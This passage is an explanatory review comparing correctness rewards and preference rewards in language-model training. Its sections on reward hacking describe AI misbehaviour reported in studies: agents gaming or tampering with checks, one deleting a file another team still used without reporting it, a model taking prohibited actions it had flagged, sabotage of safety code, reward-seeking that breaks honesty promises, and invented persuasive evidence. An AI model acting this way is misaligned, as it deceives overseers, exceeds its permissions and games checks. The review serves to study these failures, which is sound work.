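The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate on both sets of tests, the same result as assigning 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Its accuracy there was 0.9 points lower, but it was slightly more accurate on the other tests. The comparison is a little uneven because the first model was never trained to give a confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict when the first model's answers were right, which brought the calibration error down to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. RLCR did slightly better without a second model.

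Accuracy fell more in one case. For mathematics, the researchers also tried a version that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty, using 500 examples. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it had learned, so the confidence reward may not have caused the drop.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, and Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will say false things if it always answers. But an application can withhold any answer whose stated confidence falls below $c/(1+c)$, and its developers can choose $c$ after training. With the same model, a medical service could require 90% confidence and a trivia game 20%.

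## What else does a narrow task reward teach?

Besides encouraging guessing, rewarding correct answers can teach a model to pass the check without doing the task, reduce the variety of its solutions, or make it worse at things the task doesn't involve. Most research on these effects concerns mathematics, coding and *agents* (models that carry out tasks with software tools), so only some of it applies to answering questions about a passage.

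### Satisfying a check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. It is possible whenever a check accepts some bad responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compressing what people want into a simple score. Someone who asks about a passage wants an answer that is true, clear and based on the passage, but an exact-match program reduces all of this to a 1 or a 0. Training can't distinguish between responses that get the same score, so if a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended method, the model tends to learn the shortcut.

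A model has few shortcuts when it can only write an answer for a program to compare with the gold answer. It can guess, learn a pattern in the dataset's correct answers, or invent a justification, since the program ignores the reasoning, but its answer still has to match. Agents have many more shortcuts because they can often change the files, tests or logs that the check depends on. If a program only checks whether software passes its tests, an agent gets the same reward for weakening the tests as for fixing the software.

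A search tool makes question answering more like an agent task. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the situation that the test imitates. For example, an agent might find a web page that lists a benchmark's answers. Its response would match the gold answer, so the problem wouldn't show up in grading, but someone might find it by checking the agent's search log.

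### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The table shows some of the results.

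| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely even among Google's models, so modern training doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But Gray Swan tested finished products, which differ in size, data and safety training as well as in their rewards, so we can't tell from the results how much of the cheating came from training on automatic checks.

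*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Across 13 models, the rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model. R1-Zero learned mainly from automatic checks, but it also lacked V3's supervised and preference training, so either difference could explain the result.

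A model may cheat even when it understands the rules. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for actions in its cybersecurity tests that broke explicit rules or went outside the permitted scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute used a language model as a monitor to find the cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

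### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model that learns one shortcut may learn a general habit of looking for shortcuts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests this in programming. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits in a set of 13 new types when the prompt told them to look. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaws in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%, which suggests that the inclination to use new exploits transferred mostly to GPT-OSS.

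*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a dataset of 8,993 synthetic tasks whose prompts explain how the reward works. Fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor made it cheat much more on tasks where the harm was serious. The experiment trained the model by imitation, so it doesn't show that a model would learn the same behavior from rewards alone.

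In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks.

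Preventing the cheating worked, as did making the safety training more varied. A stranger remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with breaking the rules. However, a later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls this a partial remedy and cites evidence that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

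### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and then supply it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. Their method creates a disagreement between the grader and someone else:

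1. They write synthetic documents which imply that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers or users prefer another. A second set reverses the preferences.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies hold opposite beliefs.
3. They give both copies the same task and measure how much their behaviour differs. The more closely it follows the supposed wishes of the grader, the more reward-seeking the model is.

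The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could complete the work only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
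|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise if it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look trustworthy. The early version cared less about the grader. (Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.)

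On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties, neither of them the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. Later versions therefore probably hadn't just become more responsive to any new belief.

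Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because it increases reward in many training environments, whereas most specific skills help in only a few. Explicitly training a model to cheat can also increase reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. These tests covered coding and honesty. A question-answering model could in principle learn to give the answer that a dataset's key probably contains, even when the passage supports a different one, but the study didn't test this.

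### Fewer ways to be right

Training on correct answers makes a model more reliable, but it may also reduce the number of problems that the model can solve given many attempts. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem has an independent chance $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

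and a model's score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Chance on easier problem | Chance on harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Average accuracy has quadrupled, but the model is now unlikely to solve the harder problem even in 256 attempts.

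Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their starting models at small $k$ but worse at large $k$. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

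Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25.

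They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses. This is weaker evidence that all the reasoning was already in the base model, since it came from only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. A smaller model can learn methods from a stronger one that it would rarely produce on its own.

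In theory, pass@k should rise for every $k$, because with a 0/1 reward the exact solution described earlier raises the probability of a correct response on every problem that the base model can sometimes solve. The fall at large $k$ must therefore come from how real training departs from that solution. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, and the reward gives GRPO no training signal in those groups. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and may suppress the unusual approach that the harder problem needs.

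*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that when a model is divided between a right and a wrong approach to a problem, a limited number of samples can commit it to the wrong one. Making the model more decisive helps on easy problems, but on these borderline problems it needs to keep trying different approaches. General measures to preserve variety were not enough in tests by Yue and colleagues. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output helped slightly but left it behind the base model. Adding a small KL penalty gave similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128.

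### Can training produce new abilities?

Later research disputes the stronger claim that RLVR adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training rather than only the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in the validation set and in a separate test. These gains did not show in the total because even more problems became unsolvable as training continued. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

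The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned the solutions from the demonstrations, leaving little for it to discover through reinforcement learning.

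Evidence for the original claim continues to appear. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, RLVR improved the model's output without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small experiment on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls the result decisive, but the pass@64 scores would fit a 30-problem test on which the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19.

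Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so in a strict sense training can only reweight what is already there. But a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training makes it appear in half of all attempts, the model has in practice gained an ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews both sides, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This conclusion fits the evidence better than either extreme.

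Pass@k is less useful for reading comprehension. Someone who picks randomly among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so a high score may show only that the model varies its guesses. A person asking about a passage also usually sees only one answer, so pass@1 is more relevant. Lost variety matters more if an application generates several answers and selects one, or if developers want to train the model further and need it to produce correct answers to reinforce.

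### What happens to other skills

Every skill in a language model depends on the same weights, so training on one task can damage others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of earlier skills than supervised fine-tuning did at similar levels of success on a new task. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task.

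The earlier worked example shows why. Its base model gave terse correct answers 30% of the time and polished correct ones 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness would, in the limit, raise these to 60% and 40%. Supervised fine-tuning on polished demonstrations could make the model give polished correct answers every time. Both models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the base model would be 0.69 for the first and 1.61 for the second, because the demonstrations also force a change of style that the task didn't require.

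Supervised training can also keep a model close to its starting point. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised examples that minimised the divergence from the starting model, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always protect other skills. InstructGPT's scores fell on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and even a KL penalty 100 times stronger than the default didn't fully restore the smaller model's scores. Its reward came from human preferences over many kinds of prompt, which may have moved its answers further from the short ones those tests expect.

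Training with narrow rewards for correct answers has often left accuracy on other tests intact. In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, training only for correctness on HotpotQA slightly raised average accuracy on other datasets. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, methods that included supervised fine-tuning lowered scores outside mathematics, while one alternative kept them at the base model's level.

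Accuracy tests don't cover everything users care about, though. Narrow training may make a model less pleasant to talk to, besides harming calibration and abstention. HUMAINE's participants ranked many reasoning models low, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Neither observation isolates the effect of the reward, but a check on final answers doesn't reward writing that people like.

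A model that puts the grader ahead of the user can fail to follow instructions. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 followed the grader's preference instead of the user's request. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

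Effects on safety depend on what the training rewards. In the Anthropic experiment, a model misbehaved broadly after learning to cheat, but a reliable check on reading questions wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Reassuringly, OLMo-3 didn't become more likely to give in to users' challenges during its training on verifiable rewards.

### Checkers and human blind spots

Developers can usually inspect an automatic check more easily than a reward model. They can read the program, try it on awkward responses and correct any mistakes they find. The blind spots that a reward model picks up from its raters are harder to correct because they aren't in any single line of code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that agents cheated less once its environments were harder to exploit.

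However, the gaps in a checker can be hard to find. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks that were easy to cheat on and compared ways to detect the cheating. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Using a language model to judge the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, but such a judge is also a learned model with its own blind spots.

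Checkers can also contain human mistakes. People write the answer keys for question-answering datasets, and Haas and colleagues found wrong answers in SimpleQA's key. A model trained against a faulty key gets a reward for repeating the error, even if the program compares the strings precisely. Some errors in reward models are easy to correct, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing the labels on some Arena votes.

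Fixing either kind of reward may not undo what a model has already learned from it. If a model has learned a particular shortcut, a better check can stop that shortcut from being rewarded. But a model that has learned to anticipate its grader can adapt to the new check and keep getting a high reward, so training does not push it to change its underlying strategy.

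## What happened when both rewards were tried on one reading task?

Most experiments test only one kind of reward, so comparing rewards usually means comparing studies that also differ in model, task and test. An exception is an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained one model on one reading task with a general preference reward, a task-specific reward model and, in a smaller additional run, a reward for correct answers. With both learned rewards, people accepted more of the model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate. A later reassessment found that neither reward model's input included the stories the questions were about, which makes the result much harder to apply to ordinary training on human preferences.

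### How the experiment worked

The model had to pick one of two answers to each QuALITY question and write an argument for it. Wen and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, learned to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate.
2. The researchers trained two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgements of whether an answer was right, given an argument for it by a person or by GPT-4. The general one learned from 38,716 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena.
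3. They used PPO to train one copy of the Llama model against each reward model.

The task-specific judgements came from an experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judges there had no time limit but couldn't read the story. They had to rely on models that could, and a tool marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the text.

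Wen and colleagues' own evaluators did have the passage, but they had only three minutes for each question. The researchers hired 45 people and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those who were often wrong or who simply agreed with the model. They paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the starting model or a trained one.

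Each comparison used 250 questions. The starting model and the trained model were both right on 100 of them and both wrong on another 100. Only one of the models was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full set of questions.

### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

The table shows how each measure changed between the starting model and the trained one.

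| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Almost no change | −1.8 points |
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Human false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

(The two columns have different starting figures for the same starting model, probably because the choice of questions depended on what each trained model got right.)

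For the general reward, the changes that Wen and colleagues report are enough to work out where the extra approval went. Adding approval to the error rate counts accepted wrong answers twice and every right answer once. Subtracting correctness removes the right answers, so the share of accepted wrong answers changed by

$$\frac{9.4+7.4-(-1.8)}{2}=9.3\text{ points}$$

Of the 9.4 extra approvals per hundred answers, 9.3 therefore went to wrong answers and 0.1 to right ones.

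The false positive rate rose by about the same amount with both rewards, but the evaluators' error rate rose twice as much with the task-specific one. If correctness didn't change, the same arithmetic gives about 11 more accepted wrong answers per hundred and about 5 fewer accepted right ones. By the end, evaluators judging this model were wrong more than half the time. This is partly because "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, so a right answer with an unconvincing argument could add to the error rate.

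Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible evaluators couldn't have caused the result. Evaluators also hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for both models. The false positive rates are based on only about 100 questions, but a rise of 24 points is too large to be due to chance. The researchers report only one trained model for each reward, so the difference between the two rewards could partly be due to luck in training.

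### How the arguments changed

The starting model already invented evidence for its answers, but evaluators often found that evidence nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model invented more believable evidence. In one example, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

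The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes defended option A and then concluded that B was right, which revealed the mistake. The trained models tended to argue for one option throughout, and their reasoning errors were subtler. When evaluators judged the trained models' wrong answers, they were more often 100% confident that those answers were correct.

Some of the misleading quotations were real. One question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but a trained model quoted passages that made them sound like aliens. Checking that quotations appear in the story isn't enough to catch this kind of error. An evaluator would also have to find the passages the model left out.

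These changes mean the model learned to be more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Nobody asked it to deceive, and the training did not explicitly reward deception. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended".

### Rewarding only correct answers

In a third run, the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option, and people evaluated its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with either learned reward. But approval hardly improved, because the reward didn't depend on the model's arguments. Evaluators generally found these arguments unconvincing and said they weren't sure. A person using this model would get more right answers but little help in telling which ones to trust.

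Wen and colleagues take the rise in accuracy as evidence that their reinforcement learning code worked. That evidence is weaker if this run used the same shortened stories as the others, because a model can improve on two-option questions without learning to read better. The wording of the options sometimes hints at the answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and two options chose correctly 60% of the time.

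*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in grade-school mathematics. A model trained only for correctness became good at solving the problems, but people with limited time judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the untrained model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. The rewriting didn't reduce accuracy, but nobody has yet tested the rewritten solutions on people.

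### The programming experiment

Wen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of programming problems. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points with little change in correctness. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of incorrect programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had an easily spotted error. Because this reward was an automatic check, the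 result shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate even when no learned reward model is used. The reassessment later found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense programs, but the critics doubt that it explains most of the effect.

Earlier researchers had built a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect deliberate deception. It almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model trained to write such code on cue, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues trained. One possible reason is that a model trained this way doesn't represent its own wrong programs as wrong.

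### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published the reassessment in ICLR Blogposts in 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed the problems while rerunning its code. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only that this experiment is good evidence about standard RLHF. Carroll had co-written the study in which a model learned to manipulate simulated users for better ratings.

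Chandna and colleagues' first objection, from reading the code, is that both reward models scored the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument without seeing the story. Nothing checked the quotations either. The people who supplied the task-specific judgements couldn't read the story, but they knew which quotations were real. Without that information, a reward model can't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one that sounds just as good.

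The second objection is that the policy saw too little of each story to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The stories had to be shortened because the average QuALITY passage exceeds Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, but the code kept only about 482 tokens, less than an eighth of that limit. The 86–88% estimate came from GPT-4o, which seems reliable here because it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full story. But the critics asked it whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, so some of the texts that failed this test may still have contained useful clues.

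Because of these two problems, the policy usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it. The policy could still raise its reward by improving its argument. That would explain why the models the critics trained with the original code chose the same letter almost every time. These models had more or less stopped choosing between the options and were learning to argue for whichever one they usually picked.

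*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theory of what RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In its examples, an agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. Training can then lead to *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent's behaviour makes the evaluator consistently overestimate how well it did. It can also lead to *overjustification*, in which the agent does something wasteful, such as producing a long log, so that a sceptical evaluator doesn't underestimate its performance. In a reading task, invented quotations are a natural example of deceptive inflation, and piling up real quotations for an obvious answer would be an example of overjustification.

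### Training with the full story

Chandna and colleagues first reran the training with the general reward and roughly the original code. Their results matched the original: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in about 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama-2-7B.
- The policy reasoned before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and the reward model received a new prompt based on the one that Khan and colleagues had used.

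They also tried the new model and prompts without the full stories, to see how much difference the stories made.

| Setup with the general reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | About 52% | About 50% |
| New model and prompts, shortened or missing stories | Not reported | Near chance (50%) |
| New model and prompts, full stories | 49% | 72% |

The 23-point gain is too large to dismiss, and comparing the last two rows suggests that most of it depended on the stories. The gain doesn't show that the reward taught the model to read, because Llama 3.1 could probably already answer many of these questions. Training may have taught it to do so in the required format. The separate rise from 36% to 70% during training is harder to interpret because some early responses were cut off before they reached an answer.

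The critics go too far when they conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original simulation. They define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. With the new model and prompts, this didn't happen even when the text was missing, so the missing text wasn't sufficient to cause it. The definition is also too narrow. A model that scores about 50% on two-option questions can't get much worse, and the original drop of about 2 points may have been due to chance. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at 50%, the model may still be learning to persuade without becoming more accurate.

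The new prompt also made the general reward more specific to this task, with instructions to judge whether the chosen answer was correct and not to trust quotations that software hadn't matched to the story. The result therefore applies to a reward model trained on general preferences and then instructed to judge this one task.

### What the critics didn't test

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, which is the biggest gap in their work. The model trained on full stories was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would have found those errors more convincing than before. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive. Even then, the gain in accuracy would matter. If the false positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, evaluators would have accepted about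 24 wrong answers per hundred before training and about 20 afterwards, because fewer answers would have been wrong.

They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, which did worse in the original experiment. They see no reason it would avoid the same problems, since it had never been given the stories either. That is a reasonable guess, but without the rerun there is no fair comparison between the two learned rewards.

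They also did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. One run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, a type of chip used for training, and they had a small academic budget. They argue that separating the two changes would make little difference, because a result that disappears with either a newer model or a more realistic prompt is fragile. That is a fair criticism of the original result, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

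For anyone interested in the reward model's role as a judge, a more important omission is that the experiment never gave the policy the full story while hiding it from the reward model. Either both had the story or neither did, and a policy that can't see the evidence will answer poorly however good its reward model is. The experiment therefore couldn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

### The original team's reply

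The original team replied in writing that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. People who supervise AI systems rarely have time to check a long text for every answer, so the team imitated them by giving the reward model limited information. They pointed out that earlier work on AI supervision had also hidden the story from judges. They hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive, and it was trained against a reward model rather than the people it later misled. So they still consider the deception unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

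The team replied to the point about shortened stories by saying that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off long inputs. Many smaller AI companies don't have enough computing power to train on long texts, though the largest may.

The argument about judges has some merit, because real raters do approve things they haven't checked. But a model trained against a judge with no access to the story also misled human evaluators who had access to it, though only for three minutes. The reassessment doesn't overturn that finding. However, the earlier experiments gave judges verified quotations to make up for the missing story, and some also gave them an opposing argument, while the reward models in this experiment had neither.

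The argument about shortened stories is weaker. Cutting the policy's input removes evidence from the model that is supposed to answer, which doesn't imitate a hurried rater. Software may do this by default, but a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would normally fix it. The paper describes its setup as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and doesn't mention the shortening, though a very attentive reader might have noticed that its table of training data lists only the question and options as the model's input. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when a judge can't check answers than of what usually happens in RLHF.

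### Breadth or information?

Together, the two studies cover both broad and narrow rewards, with and without good information about the right answer.

| Reward | Judge had neither the story nor the gold answer | Judge had the story or the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Accuracy fell by 1.8 points, and the false positive rate rose by 23.5 | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no human study |
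| Task-specific | Accuracy barely changed, and the false positive rate rose by 24.1 | Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less |

Accuracy differs between the table's columns but hardly between its rows. A reward model trained on this task did no better than one trained on general chat when neither could see the evidence. A general reward model that could see the story could apparently support a large gain. The experiments differ in other ways, including the model, the prompts and how much of the story the policy saw, so the table can't show that a reward model's breadth never matters. But it makes it hard to attribute the original result to the reward being too general.

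Khan and colleagues provide some evidence on the combination the critics didn't test, in which the model has the story and the judge doesn't. When a single model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, the judge became less accurate as the model became more persuasive. The researchers made it more persuasive without further training, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and selecting the best. When two models argued for opposite answers, greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after such a debate, compared with 78% after hearing from one model.

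*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also hid the stories from judges, gives three reasons why a single arguing model helps a judge less than a debate does. The judge doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is, can't compare the two arguments, and is easier to exploit without an opponent to object. All three applied to Wen and colleagues' reward models, which saw one argument for one answer.

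A judge can also have all the relevant text and still be unable to use it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model read each problem and the whole solution, then gave the reward. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the reward was instead based on matching the gold answer, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. With an even weaker judge, the reward hacking started sooner. The judge had the full problem and everything else it needed to work out the answer, so fixing the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found wouldn't necessarily prevent reward hacking in a harder task.

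## Can the two rewards be combined?

The two rewards can be combined, and developers of reasoning models already use both, usually in successive stages of training. A single update can also use both, either by adding the scores or by ranking responses on correctness and using preferences only to break ties. A different approach is to narrow the judgement by asking people or another model whether an answer meets specific criteria.

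### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, without supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer passed an automatic check and whether the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

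But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward didn't depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training hadn't included.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
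2. It trained on automatic checks again, with an extra reward for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language.
3. It imitated about 800,000 more examples. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that about 600,000 were correct solutions sampled from the previous stage's model, after DeepSeek had removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.
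4. It trained with both kinds of reward, using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general prompts.

The language reward slightly lowered accuracy, which DeepSeek accepted in return for readable reasoning.

In the last stage, the two kinds of reward mostly applied to different prompts, so they seldom conflicted on the same response. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and the researchers kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. The reward model scored only the final summary the user would read, which limited its influence on the reasoning. DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training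 on them could lead to reward hacking.

The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of its stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| FRAMES, questions on long documents (%) | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| SimpleQA, recall of facts (%) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
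| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, chat (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
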